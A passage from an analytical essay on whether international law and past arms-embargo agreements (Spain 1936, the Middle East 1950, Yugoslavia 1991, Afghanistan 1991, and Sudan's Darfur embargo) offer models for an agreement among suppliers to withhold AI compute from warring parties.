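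The wide sanctions on Russia are hard to reconcile with this rule, and lawyers disagree about whether it still binds. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that states gave up impartiality when they outlawed war in 1928 and again in the UN Charter of 1945, and that they may therefore arm the victim of an aggressor. Tang replies that people often disagree about who the victim is, and that every supplier can claim to be helping one. She considers neutrality compulsory unless the UN Charter overrides it or a state has a recognised excuse. One excuse is a collective countermeasure, a proportionate step that states other than the victim take against a very serious breach of international law. She thinks this could probably justify aid to Ukraine.

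An agreement to withhold compute from both sides avoids this dispute, since Article 9 requires restrictions to apply equally to both. States that wanted to cut off only the aggressor would have to rely on Tang's excuse or Hathaway and Shapiro's argument.

### Arming rebels in a civil war

Neutrality law covers only wars between states, a limit that Tang accepts, as do Cordey and Kohler. Most of the wars in which foreign suppliers compete are civil wars, where the main restraint is the principle of non-intervention. It forbids states from coercing one another on matters each is entitled to decide for itself, such as who governs it.

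The leading case is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, decided in 1986. The United States had given money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistic support to the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support was unlawful intervention. It also held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force, but that merely funding them was not.

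This reasoning suits compute well because it doesn't depend on a list of military goods. A government that gave rebels chips to guide drones, or rented servers for them abroad, would be helping them fight in much the same way as one that sent intelligence or cash. That would very probably be unlawful intervention. It might also be a use of force, but that is less certain. Delivering a drone-guidance system with instructors resembles arming and training the rebels, so it is more likely to count as force than renting them general-purpose computing capacity, which is closer to giving them money.

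The United Nations International Law Commission noted in an annex on non-intervention that the principle's exact content and limits do not seem to have been clearly settled. Private supply is one uncertain area. A 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly forbids states to tolerate armed activities aimed at violently overthrowing another state's government, which could apply to a state that knowingly lets a company sell compute to rebels. But in a 2005 ruling on fighting between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a government's mere failure to act against rebels in a remote border area as toleration. A state that did not know who was using a rented compute account would have at least as good a defence.

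### Arming the government

International law treats aid to rebels in a civil war differently from aid to the government. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice remarked that a state may intervene at a government's request, and that the principle of non-intervention would mean little if the opposition could also invite intervention. On that view, a state may lawfully send chips to the government's army but not to the rebels.

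Many scholars think the permission lapses once a real civil war begins. They argue that a government that has lost much of the country can't speak for all of it, and that foreign arms would take the choice of ruler away from the population. Defenders of the permission answer that a recognised government represents the state until someone replaces it, and that outsiders need to know whose invitation counts. State practice favours the defenders. France sent troops to Mali in 2013 and Russia sent aircraft to Syria in 2015, both at the request of governments that had lost large areas to armed groups.

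The Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, took the opposite position in *The Principle of Non-Intervention in Civil Wars* (1975). The preamble says that unlawful help for one side often leads to interference for the other. Article 2 would bar outside states from helping either side, including by supplying weapons or other war material or allowing anyone else to supply them. It is therefore stricter about private sales than the 1907 treaties.

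All three test cases could breach the resolution. The shipment might count as war material. The cloud contract might count as economic aid likely to influence the outcome, or might make the host state's territory a base of supplies. Hosting the model might count as transmitting military information. Article 3 allows a state to continue technical or economic aid that is unlikely to have a substantial effect on the war, which would cover a ministry's payroll system but not a service that searches drone footage.

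The resolution doesn't bind states, and governments have kept sending military aid to one another during civil wars. It is still the closest existing text to a rule that covers suppliers on both sides. One weakness is that Article 5 is unclear about what a supplier may do when its rival breaks the rule. It permits aid to the other party only if the aid complies with the UN Charter and other international law, and lawyers disagree about what those allow.

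### Security Council embargoes

The UN Security Council can forbid supply that would otherwise be lawful, including supply to a government. An embargo under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member state. The usual wording, which a European Union act on North Korea repeats, bans "arms and related materiel of all types". It gives examples, among them ammunition, spare parts, and vehicles and other equipment for military use. Many embargoes, including the one Resolution 1970 imposed on Libya in 2011, also ban technical assistance, training and financial or other assistance related to military activities.

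None of this wording mentions computers. 38 North's *Further Shades of Grey* (2015) observes that resolutions tend to use vague language that all the Council's members can accept, which leaves each government room to interpret them. The arguments for including chips are that the list of examples is open-ended and that servers installed in an artillery headquarters are military equipment in an ordinary sense. The main argument against is that the Council has named dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, when it wanted to ban them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded that in 2019 the UN embargoes on Iran and North Korea covered items on two international lists of dual-use nuclear and missile technology, and that the embargo on Somalia covered certain components for improvised bombs. Naming these items would have been largely unnecessary if the standard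 formula already included dual-use goods.

Whether the rules cover dual-use goods remains unsettled. SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, calls this an "already difficult question" that the spread of drones has made more pressing. The United Nations (2024) panel that monitors the Libyan embargo reported that armed groups had obtained military equipment as well as equipment the panel considered dual-use.

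Rented compute may be easier to fit under an embargo than shipped chips. The phrase "other assistance related to military activities" describes an army's cloud contract fairly well, and it is hard to deny that a hosted model that sorts intercepted communications for a general staff is assistance. A provider could object that the Council meant instructors and mechanics, not a commercial service open to anyone. Where an embargo bans only goods, rented compute is harder to cover than shipped chips.

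Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, tells AI companies to use a three-step test to decide whether a product counts as "arms or related matériel", particularly if their software resembles controlled dual-use technology. Companies first consider the nature of the product. If that leaves doubt, they ask whether its intended or actual use has "intrinsic military utility", and if doubt remains, whether the user's identity suggests such a use. The first step would seldom catch a data-centre chip, but a later one probably would if the chip were bound for a signals-intelligence unit. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, DFAT also warns about transfers of software and about technical services that help customers use banned goods. The test is Australia's interpretation for its own sanctions law, but other governments could adopt it without waiting for a new resolution.

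The Council can also write wider bans when its members agree. In 2016 it extended the North Korean embargo to any item, except food and medicine, that could directly help develop the operational capabilities of the country's armed forces. In 2017 it banned machinery under a range of customs codes that includes computers and integrated circuits. Similar wording in another embargo would undoubtedly cover shipments of AI chips.

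A Security Council embargo is hard to pass because it needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. A proposed embargo on South Sudan failed in December 2016 with seven votes, and a later one passed in July 2018 with exactly nine, more than four years into that country's civil war. An embargo is least likely in a war where a permanent member backs one side. The United States or China could veto one to protect both a client state and its own chip industry. Even when an embargo passes, it may cover only part of a country, as the Darfur embargo does, or exempt the government's forces. SWP warns that such exemptions make monitoring harder and carry a high risk of diversion from official stocks.

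### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets common rules for approving arms sales. Article 2 covers eight categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds their ammunition, and Article 4 adds parts and components exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble the weapons.

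For these goods, Article 6 forbids a sale that would violate a Security Council embargo or other treaty obligations. It also forbids a sale if the exporting state knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't forbid the sale, Article 7 requires the state to weigh the risk that the arms would undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse the sale if that risk is overriding even after precautions.

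An AI chip in a server is in none of the treaty's eight categories, so these tests never apply to it. The small processors inside drones come closest to being covered. A supplier that exported guidance modules together with airframes and warheads, ready to assemble, might come under Article 4, provided that its government counted the finished drone as a combat aircraft or a missile. Article 4 would not cover a box of the same modules sold to an electronics distributor. Cloud contracts and hosted models are even less likely to be covered, because the treaty regulates transfers of equipment, not services.

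A government may go further, since Article 5 encourages parties to apply the treaty to the broadest range of conventional arms. The parties could also amend the treaty, by a three-quarters majority if they can't reach consensus, but an amendment binds only those that accept it.

Amending the Arms Trade Treaty to cover compute would still leave out several important suppliers, including the governments with the most control over AI chips. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have also signed without ratifying. Russia and India never signed, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member, has not joined. China joined in 2020, and the Netherlands and South Korea are also parties.

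### Helping a client to break the law

A supplier state can also share responsibility for its client's unlawful acts. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for it to commit. The International Court of Justice accepted this rule as customary law in 2007.

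The article doesn't list goods, so whether it applies to a chip doesn't depend on whether the chip is a weapon. If an army used a foreign government's data centre to select civilians for attack, providing the data centre would be a form of help. Lawyers disagree about what the supplier must know or intend. Under the Commission's commentary, the supplier must have intended to facilitate the unlawful act, but others think it is enough to know with near certainty that the help would facilitate it.

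This rule is stricter for services than for goods because of timing. A government that ships chips can be judged only on what it knew when it sent them, but one that provides a cloud service is helping for as long as the service runs. If it receives credible reports of war crimes in March and keeps the service running in April, it can no longer claim it didn't know. When a private company runs the service, the government may only have granted a licence or a subsidy, and what the company learns from its customer's requests doesn't automatically count as the government's knowledge.

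Article 16 covers help to states but not to rebels, a gap that other law partly fills. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate the minimum rules of the Geneva Conventions. In 2024, Nicaragua asked the court to halt German arms exports to Israel. The court refused to issue an emergency order, but it reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that arms they transfer to a party to a conflict might be used to violate those conventions. The reminder was about arms, so a seller of compute could argue that it didn't apply to them.

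These rules may stop particular services, such as a model used to choose unlawful targets. But they don't forbid supplying a party that fights within the law, so they can't by themselves prevent two suppliers from sustaining a long war.

### What a new agreement would have to add

Closing some of the gaps would not require a new treaty. The Security Council could name AI chips, remote access and hosted models in its next embargo, and governments could interpret existing embargoes the way Australia interprets its own sanctions. Aid to rebels is already largely unlawful, whatever form it takes.

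The largest remaining gap is compute for a recognised government in a civil war where no embargo applies. Supplying it is lawful under the prevailing view, so only a promise by the government's supplier can stop it. While that aid continues, the rebels' supplier has little reason to obey the existing ban on supplying rebels. The same gap arises in any war where a permanent member of the Security Council backs a side and vetoes an embargo. A group of suppliers could close the gap by agreeing among themselves to withhold compute, which wouldn't require the Council's approval.

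Private rentals of compute are the other major gap. No general rule clearly requires a government to find out whether its cloud companies serve a party to a war, or to stop them if they do. An agreement could create that duty, but it would bind only the states that joined, and a company could move the contract to a data centre in a state that had not joined.

Suppliers would also need a more precise definition of restricted compute than the law gives them. Nearly every rule that might cover compute depends on the compute's purpose, its effect or what the supplier knew, and two rival suppliers will judge those differently during a war. An agreement could instead specify kinds of chip, amounts of rented capacity and named military users. Each supplier could then check whether the other had complied without first agreeing whether a chip is war material.

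## Earlier agreements to stop arming the sides

States have several times agreed not to arm either side of a war. Four varied examples are the Non-Intervention Agreement on Spain (1936), the Tripartite Declaration on the Middle East (1950), the UN embargo on Yugoslavia (1991) and the US-Soviet agreement on Afghanistan (1991).

### Spain: states that signed and kept supplying

In July 1936 part of the Spanish army rebelled against the elected government of the Republic. General Francisco Franco soon became leader of the rebels, or Nationalists, and Germany and Italy soon supplied them with aircraft. The Republic asked France for arms. The French prime minister, Léon Blum, sympathised with the Republic but feared that openly arming it could start a civil war in France. In August his government proposed that European states refuse arms to both sides. Britain quickly accepted in principle, and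 by 24 August Italy, the Soviet Union and Germany had joined. Eventually 27 states took part.

The Non-Intervention Agreement in the Spanish Civil War was a set of parallel declarations, not a treaty. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Non-Intervention Committee* calls it an oral pledge, but Norman Padelford's *The International Non-Intervention Agreement and the Spanish Civil War* (1937) cites published texts of the declarations. Padelford lists 21 classes of war material, including rifles, warships, aircraft engines and wireless sets for war purposes. Oil is not on his list, and most vehicles count only if designed exclusively for war. American and British companies sold the Nationalists about 3.5 million tons of oil on credit, more than twice what the Republic imported. A list like this would probably also have left out general-purpose AI chips.

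A Non-Intervention Committee met in London from 9 September 1936. It took complaints only from member governments, so neither side in the Spanish Civil War could bring one, and it had no power to punish anyone.

Germany and Italy never stopped supplying Franco. At its peak the Italian force in Spain had almost 45,000 men, and Germany kept about 5,600 there. Stalin banned arms exports to Spain in August, but the first Soviet tanks and planes reached the port of Cartagena in mid-October. By then the rebels had been getting German and Italian help for two months, according to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Soviet T-26 tank*. The museum puts Soviet deliveries at 700 aircraft, about half the number that Germany and Italy sent. Military History Matters' *The Spanish Civil War* gives an estimate of up to 1,000 and says that the Soviet archives conflict. The Soviet government held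 that it was no more bound by the agreement than the others were. Suppliers in the repeated contest described earlier behave the same way, abstaining until they see a rival supplying.

Poland broke the agreement for money. It joined on 27 August, and its first shipment to the Republic left on 9 September, the day the committee first met. Historians have identified 54 shipments. Brokers got papers that named buyers in Uruguay, Mexico or Greece, often by bribing consular officials, and about 20 of the ships sailed under Panama's flag. Poland earned some $40 million, mostly for obsolete weapons at 20% to 30% above the normal price. Its government had no particular interest in a Republican victory and disliked Soviet influence in Spain. An agreement designed only around the main rivals can miss a seller of this kind, and cloud companies with spare capacity would have a similar motive.

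### The patrols of 1937

The committee spent the winter designing an inspection scheme. Germany and Italy delayed it by insisting that it cover air transport, which was impractical because aircraft could land in fields. In late January 1937 they became much more cooperative. By then they had sent, or were about to send, most of what they intended, and a working ban would mainly have hurt the Republic.

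The scheme took full effect in April. A merchant ship from a member state bound for Spain had to stop at a port such as Dover, Gibraltar, Marseille or Palermo to pick up an observer, who checked the cargo. Warships off the Spanish coast checked that the ship was carrying an observer. Other observers watched the French border. Portugal refused international inspectors and admitted only British ones. In a statement that Padelford reprints, it called the presence of international inspectors a "terrible precedent" for small countries.

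The committee divided the coast into sectors. Time's *Spain Disease Area* reported that the Soviet Union refused the stretch of the Bay of Biscay it was offered, so Britain, France, Germany and Italy did the patrolling. Germany and Italy, Franco's two main suppliers, got much of the Mediterranean coast and so were watching the ports of his enemy, the Republic, which held most of that coast. Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in March that the scheme put no neutral observers on the warships.

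An article in The Spectator (1937) describes how little the patrols could do. Warships had to let through any merchant ship that raised the Spanish flag. Ships from states outside the agreement, such as Panama, were also exempt, and arms could still come by air. A warship that found a breach could only report it. By late July inspectors had reported no forbidden cargo, and a British minister said the board running the scheme thought it was working well "so far as it goes". According to the article, inspectors had nothing to report because nobody smuggling arms would choose a ship that had to carry an observer.

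In the same month, Eden conceded that arms had been reaching Spain on ships flying the flags of states outside the agreement, but added that the gap had not helped only one side (Hansard, 1937). He was right, since Poland's shipments to the Republic also used it.

Arms deliveries by sea fell during the nine weeks of the full patrol, but Franco's suppliers had already stocked him up, so the patrol may have caused little of the drop. In late May Republican aircraft bombed the German warship *Deutschland* and killed 31 sailors, and German ships shelled Almería in return. In June Germany claimed that a submarine had fired torpedoes at its cruiser *Leipzig*. Germany would not let the French question the crew, and the ship's captain later reported that it had been a false alarm. Germany and Italy used the incident to leave the patrol on 23 June. Portugal then withdrew its permission for the British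 observers, and in August the committee gave up on naval patrols.

A different naval patrol followed within weeks, after Italian submarines had been secretly attacking merchant ships to cut off Soviet supplies to the Republic. On 10 September 1937 nine states met at Nyon, in Switzerland, and within five days they agreed that their navies would attack, and if possible sink, any submarine that illegally attacked a merchant ship. The submarine attacks largely ceased. It helped that Italy had stayed away and could not obstruct the talks, that the question was narrow, and that the British and French navies were protecting their own countries' ships. But Mussolini had already ordered the attacks to stop before the conference met, so the patrols may only have discouraged him from starting again. Their task was also much easier than enforcing an embargo, because they were protecting merchant ships,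 including those carrying arms.

Opinions of the agreement differed sharply at the time. The Spectator's *Non-Intervention* argued that governments had kept it far more often than they had broken it, and that it had eased tension when a European war was most likely. Claude Bowers, the American ambassador to Spain, called it a "dishonest farce" in an August 1937 report quoted by the University of Nevada, Reno. Padelford credits the agreement, "along with other things perhaps", with keeping the war inside Spain for its first year. That may be true, though none of the main suppliers wanted a general war in 1937 anyway.

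The Republic lost the most from the agreement because, as the recognised government, it would normally have been free to buy arms abroad. Its foreign minister complained that the agreement treated it the same as the rebels. France closed its border to arms for long periods and Britain largely kept to the agreement, but Germany and Italy did not. Franco won the war in the spring of 1939.

### The Middle East: a customer finds another seller

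After the first war between Israel and its Arab neighbours ended in armistices in 1949, the United States, Britain and France controlled most of the arms trade with the region. In the Tripartite Declaration of May 1950, they opposed an arms race between the Arab states and Israel but still allowed sales. They agreed to judge each request by what the buyer needed for internal security, self-defence and the defence of the region, and to sell only to states that promised not to attack others. They also promised to act if any state was preparing to violate the frontiers or armistice lines.

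Officials from the three countries exchanged information about planned sales through the Near East Arms Coordinating Committee. The committee had no binding veto, and it sent no inspectors, so it depended on each government to report its own deals. The three governments also had different interests. Britain had treaties with several Arab states and wanted to keep arming them, while France was growing closer to Israel, partly because Egypt supported the rebels in French Algeria.

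The arrangement still restrained the supply of heavy weapons for about five years, mainly because buyers had few alternatives. In February 1955, Israeli troops raided an Egyptian base in Gaza and exposed the weakness of Egypt's army. The Egyptian leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked Washington for arms but disliked its terms. In September he announced a deal with Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union. Estimates vary, but he probably bought around 200 tanks and more than 100 jet aircraft, and he could pay largely in cotton.

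Neither Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet Union had signed the declaration, so they broke no promise. The Western limits had created their opportunity. An outsider's offer is worth most to a buyer everyone else has refused, and the outsider can ask for political influence as well as money. China could be in the same position if it stayed outside an agreement to withhold compute.

The agreement soon failed among its members as well. In June 1956 France secretly promised Israel many more jets and tanks than it had told its partners about. That October Israel attacked Egypt together with Britain and France, two of the three states that had promised to oppose aggression in the region.

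Bringing the Soviet Union into the agreement might not have been enough. In April 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested that the Soviet Union could join a UN embargo on arms to the region. The following month Egypt recognised the communist government of China, which did not then hold China's seat at the UN. Historians often give Nasser's fear of an embargo as one reason, because China, being outside the UN, could have gone on selling him arms.

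The limits hurt Egypt most while they worked, because it could not rearm after the Gaza raid. Their failure then hurt Israel. Once the Czechoslovak weapons began to arrive, Israel feared that it would be outmatched and looked to France for a secret supply of its own.

### Yugoslavia: one embargo for unequal armies

Yugoslavia began to break apart in June 1991, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence. The federal army, which Serbs dominated by then, fought both. On 25 September the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 713, which banned all deliveries of weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia's own government supported the ban. It had a large army, full depots and arms factories, while its opponents were still looking for weapons.

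Bosnia and Herzegovina became independent in the spring of 1992, but the Council kept the embargo in force across all of the former Yugoslavia. War began in Bosnia almost at once. When the federal army formally withdrew that May, it left many of its soldiers and most of its heavy weapons to the Bosnian Serbs. They had several hundred tanks, while the Bosnian government had perhaps a few dozen and too few rifles for its men.

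This embargo had far stronger enforcement than the agreement on Spain. It bound every UN member, and from 1993 ships from NATO and the Western European Union, a European defence body, patrolled the Adriatic together. They challenged about 74,000 vessels and boarded almost 6,000 before the operation ended in 1996. They could stop a suspect ship and divert it to port, which the warships off Spain could not do.

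Arms still came by air and land. In April 1994 Croatia's president asked whether the United States would object if Iranian weapons crossed his country on their way to Bosnia. American diplomats replied, on orders from Washington, that they had "no instructions", which he rightly took as permission. Croatia kept a share of the weapons in exchange for letting them through. It gained from having a long coast, friends abroad and control of the routes into Bosnia. That November the United States stopped helping to enforce the embargo against Bosnia, though it had voted for Resolution 713.

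The Bosnian government challenged the arms embargo at the International Court of Justice in 1993, in a case against Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. Bosnia argued that a state cannot use its right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter if nobody may sell it weapons. It also argued that an embargo could not override the duty to prevent genocide. It asked the court to declare, while the case continued, that Bosnia was entitled to obtain arms.

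The court refused because it could order interim measures only against the parties to the case, and Bosnia was in effect asking for a statement of the law for every other country. Judge Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed to the court for this case, wrote separately that the embargo might be making UN members unwilling supporters of genocide, but he did not declare it void. Defenders of the embargo could point to the rest of Article 51, under which the right of self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Bosnia's obvious answer was that the Council's measures had not brought peace, and the court never decided who was right.

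Bosnia's supporters also tried to exempt its government from the arms embargo. Their proposal received six votes in the Security Council in June 1993, three short of the nine it needed, and the other nine members abstained. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, had warned that sending more weapons would create a "level killing field". He and others expected the Bosnian Serbs to attack harder before the new weapons arrived, and Russia to respond by sending the Bosnian Serbs more arms. Britain and France would probably also have withdrawn their troops from the UN force that protected aid convoys if the proposal had passed.

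The course of the war does not settle the argument. About 100,000 people died, more of them in 1992 than in any other year, so lifting the embargo in mid-1993 would have come too late for many. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town that UN troops were supposed to protect, and murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. That summer and autumn a rearmed Croatian army and Bosnian government forces took territory from the Serbs, NATO bombed Serb positions, and the parties agreed to peace in November. Critics of the embargo can reasonably say that the Serbs made concessions only after the military balance had moved against them. Its defenders can answer that changing the balance took NATO's aircraft as well as smuggled weapons, and that Croatia's offensive drove well over 100,000 Serbs from their homes.

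On Anderson's theory, arming the Bosnian government in 1992 might have turned a lopsided war into a longer and more even one. But not arming it risked a quick victory for forces that were killing and expelling civilians, which isn't necessarily better than a long war.

### When an equal ban is unequal

The complaint about Resolution 713 applies to any agreement that treats both sides alike. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms in the war, as in the simple contest used earlier. The stronger side starts with 8 units and the weaker side with 2. If outside suppliers send 10 units to each, the weaker side has 12 of the 30 units and a 40% chance of winning. If a ban stops all supplies, the weaker side has only its original 2 of the 10 units and a 20% chance.

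A ban on supplying compute could also favour one side, though in an unusual way, because a party can own compute or rent it. If a government had 500 AI chips in its own building and a rebel force rented 500 abroad, a ban on both shipments and rentals would cut off all the rebels' compute within hours, while the government would keep its chips until they failed or became obsolete. A ban on shipments alone would favour the rebels, who could go on renting newer chips while the government could not replace its own. Suppliers would therefore favour one party by their choice of which routes to close, even if they didn't mean to. This is inference, since no such ban has existed.

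The objection has three good replies. First, exempting the weaker side would amount to taking that side, and the other side's supplier would have little reason to sign. Second, stocks run down, so an initial advantage shrinks in a long war if the ban holds. Third, unrestricted supply isn't neutral either, because it favours the side with the more generous foreign backers. In Spain that was Franco's side, and a ban that everyone obeyed might well have helped the Republic. The Republic suffered because some states obeyed a rule that applied equally to both sides while others broke it, whereas Bosnia would have been at a disadvantage even if every state had obeyed.

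None of these replies would have satisfied a Bosnian commander in 1992, who could not wait for his enemy's stocks to run down. The objection is strongest when one side has a large lead at the start of the ban and the war could end before that lead disappears.

### Afghanistan: two suppliers stop

By 1988 the Soviet Union was ready to leave Afghanistan, but not to abandon the government it had been defending in Kabul. The Geneva Accords, signed that April, set a timetable for Soviet troops to go home. In a separate part of the accords, Afghanistan and Pakistan promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, so Pakistan could no longer let the mujahideen train or receive arms on its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed as guarantors, but the mujahideen who were fighting the Kabul government took no part.

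The accords did not require the two great powers to stop their own military aid. The United States had proposed that both stop, which diplomats called "negative symmetry". The Soviet government refused because it had long-standing obligations to Kabul. The United States then announced that it would feel free to arm the mujahideen as long as the Soviet Union armed the Kabul government, which became known as "positive symmetry". This policy contradicted Pakistan's promise, since American weapons reached the mujahideen through Pakistan.

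A UN mission of about 50 officers monitored the accords. They could observe the Soviet withdrawal, which finished on time in February 1989, but could do little about arms crossing a long mountain border with the help of Pakistan's intelligence service. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, recalled that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told Ronald Reagan he would lie about the supplies, as he had for eight years.

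The Afghan president, Mohammad Najibullah, lasted three more years with Soviet fuel, food, cash and weapons worth perhaps $3 billion a year, though many foreign observers had expected him to fall within months. The mujahideen failed to take Jalalabad in 1989, and neither side could defeat the other, much as Anderson's theory would predict.

The change came from Moscow, where hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991. Their failure discredited the officials who most wanted to keep supporting Najibullah. On 13 September the American secretary of state, James Baker, and his Soviet counterpart, Boris Pankin, announced that both countries would stop sending weapons to any Afghan side from 1 January 1992, and urged other suppliers to stop too. The two countries set up no body to check compliance, but both apparently kept their word.

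By then, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to stop arming the sides in Afghanistan. The United States had lost its main reason to be in the war when Soviet troops left, and the Soviet government could barely pay its own bills. Neither supplier still cared much who won, so inspectors weren't needed to make them stop. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, and the fuel and money for Kabul ended along with the weapons.

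Najibullah depended on that aid to pay militias for their loyalty. Early in 1992 the most important militia commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, defected to the mujahideen in the north. Najibullah's government collapsed in April, less than four months after the cut-off. The mujahideen lost American aid too, but they still had money and arms from Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and private donors, as well as the weapons they captured. The same rule again affected the two sides very differently, this time because Najibullah had a single patron and the mujahideen had several.

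After Kabul fell, the mujahideen parties fought one another for the capital and destroyed much of it. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Iran and later Russia and other neighbours supported different factions, and the country was full of weapons from the previous decade. The Taliban appeared in 1994, received help from Pakistan and took Kabul in 1996. The agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had ended their own competition, but other suppliers kept the war going with less money.

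### Inspectors, outsiders and the limits of four cases

| | Spain, 1936–39 | Middle East, 1950–55 | Yugoslavia, 1991–95 | Afghanistan, 1988–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 27 European states | United States, Britain and France | The UN Security Council, for all UN members | Afghanistan and Pakistan in 1988; the United States and Soviet Union in 1991 |
| What they restricted | War material, and foreign volunteers from 1937 | Arms beyond the buyer's defensive needs | All weapons and military equipment | Interference from 1988; American and Soviet weapons from 1992 |
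| Who checked | Observers on ships and borders, and four navies | A committee that compared planned sales | A UN committee and a naval force | 50 UN officers for the 1988 accords; no inspectors for the 1991 agreement |
| Who broke or bypassed it | Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Poland and sometimes France | The Soviet bloc from outside, France from inside | Iran and Croatia, with American consent, among others | Pakistan broke the 1988 promise; it and Saudi Arabia were outside the 1991 agreement |
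| What followed | A Nationalist victory | An arms race and the 1956 war | Stronger anti-Serb forces, NATO bombing and a peace agreement | The fall of Kabul and a war among the victors |
| Who lost by it | The Republic | Egypt at first, then Israel | The Bosnian government | Najibullah's government |

The amount of inspection does not explain which states kept their promises. The patrols around Yugoslavia were the largest, but arms still got through. Both signatories appear to have kept the 1991 agreement on Afghanistan, which had no inspectors. They had already lost most of their reason to cheat, however, so the case does not show that inspection is useless. States are also likely to ask for inspectors when they expect cheating, so agreements with inspectors may look less effective than they are.

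A better explanation for the failures in Spain is that cheaters faced no consequences when they were found out. Britain had broken Italy's naval codes and knew who was attacking merchant ships, but its government avoided naming Italy because it still hoped to pull Mussolini away from Hitler. As worked out earlier, whether restraint lasts depends on how long a cheater can benefit before its rival responds. That delay includes the time a government takes to decide whether to respond, which for Britain was much longer than the time it took to find out. Detecting a rented compute account quickly would do little good if the government that learned of it had a trade deal or an alliance to protect.

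Inspectors can also cover only the routes that an agreement names. Arms for Spain shifted to aircraft and to ships flying exempt flags, and arms for Bosnia shifted to Croatian roads. If inspectors watched only chip exports, armies could rent computing capacity abroad, and a finding of no violations would be little evidence that their supply had stopped.

Outsiders caused problems in all four cases, but in different ways. The Soviet bloc, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia could sell or give arms because the relevant agreements did not include them. Panama supplied no arms itself but let ships carrying them sail under its flag. A state with a single large data centre could play a similar role in a compute agreement. Universal membership would not necessarily prevent such problems, since the Yugoslavia embargo bound Iran and Croatia and both ignored it.

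The four cases are weak evidence for any general rule. Arms kept coming from somewhere in each of them, but even if only half of all such agreements failed in that way, four chosen at random would all fail one time in sixteen. These four were also not chosen at random, since they are famous mostly because they went wrong. Agreements that quietly worked are harder to notice, and so are the unofficial limits that suppliers sometimes observe without announcing them, such as those Anderson found in Angola.

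It is also hard to say what would have happened without each agreement. Franco might have won anyway, and the government in Kabul might have fallen just because the Soviet Union collapsed. The cases are most useful for showing specific ways an agreement can fail, since one clear example proves that a failure is possible. They can't show how likely the same failure would be for compute, which a provider can sometimes switch off after delivery, unlike a rifle.

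## Sudan: an arms embargo, an outside supplier and its access to AI chips

The war in Sudan repeats several problems from those earlier cases. An arms embargo covers only one region, and outside states arm both sides. Investigators link one side more closely to the United Arab Emirates than to any other state, and the Emirates get weapons and AI chips from the United States.

The war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force under his former deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, militias the government had used against rebels in the western region of Darfur. By late 2026 the army held most of the north and east and the RSF most of the south and west, according to Eurasia Review's *Sudan’s Drone War Harms Civilians*. The war has killed at least 59,000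 people and displaced some 13 million, and the true death toll may be much higher, according to *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue*, an AP report carried by Boston 25 News.

### Why the embargo covers only Darfur

The UN Security Council wrote the embargo for an earlier war. Rebels in Darfur rose against the government in 2003, and the government responded with air attacks and the Janjaweed militias. In 2004 the Council banned arms for non-state forces in Darfur, and in 2005 it extended the ban to all the warring parties there, including the government. Fighting has since spread across Sudan, but the Council has never extended the embargo beyond Darfur. A foreign state can therefore sell drones to the army for use around Khartoum without breaching the embargo, but not for use in Darfur. The RSF has its headquarters in Nyala, in South Darfur, so a supplier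 that flies weapons there breaches the embargo.

Russia, which backs the government and has a veto, is the main obstacle to a wider embargo. In September 2025 some countries suggested extending the embargo to the neighbouring region of Kordofan, and Russia flatly refused, according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *L'embargo de l'ONU sur les armes vers le Darfour prolongé d'un an* (2025).

The United States tried again in August 2026. Radio Tamazuj's *U.S. seeks Sudan-wide arms embargo, including drones* (2026) reports that the American draft would have extended the embargo to all of Sudan, stated that it covered drones, drone systems and related technologies, and added experts to the UN panel that monitors the sanctions. Dabanga's *UN Security Council and Sudan* reports that Massad Boulos, an adviser to the US president, told the Security Council that military support from more than 12 countries had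 prolonged the war. Britain, France and Denmark supported the draft.

Sudan's ambassador objected that the army had a right to buy weapons in self-defence, much as Bosnia had argued in 1993. He also said that a national embargo would equate the army with the RSF, according to Sudan Tribune (2026). China warned that the change could worsen the humanitarian crisis and break up the country. Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, asked why the United States wanted the embargo now, when the army had the advantage, and not in 2023, when the RSF was threatening Khartoum. The United States answered that cutting off both sides would push them to negotiate. Her question still has some force, because a ban that everyone obeyed would most hurt whichever side was using imported weapons to advance.

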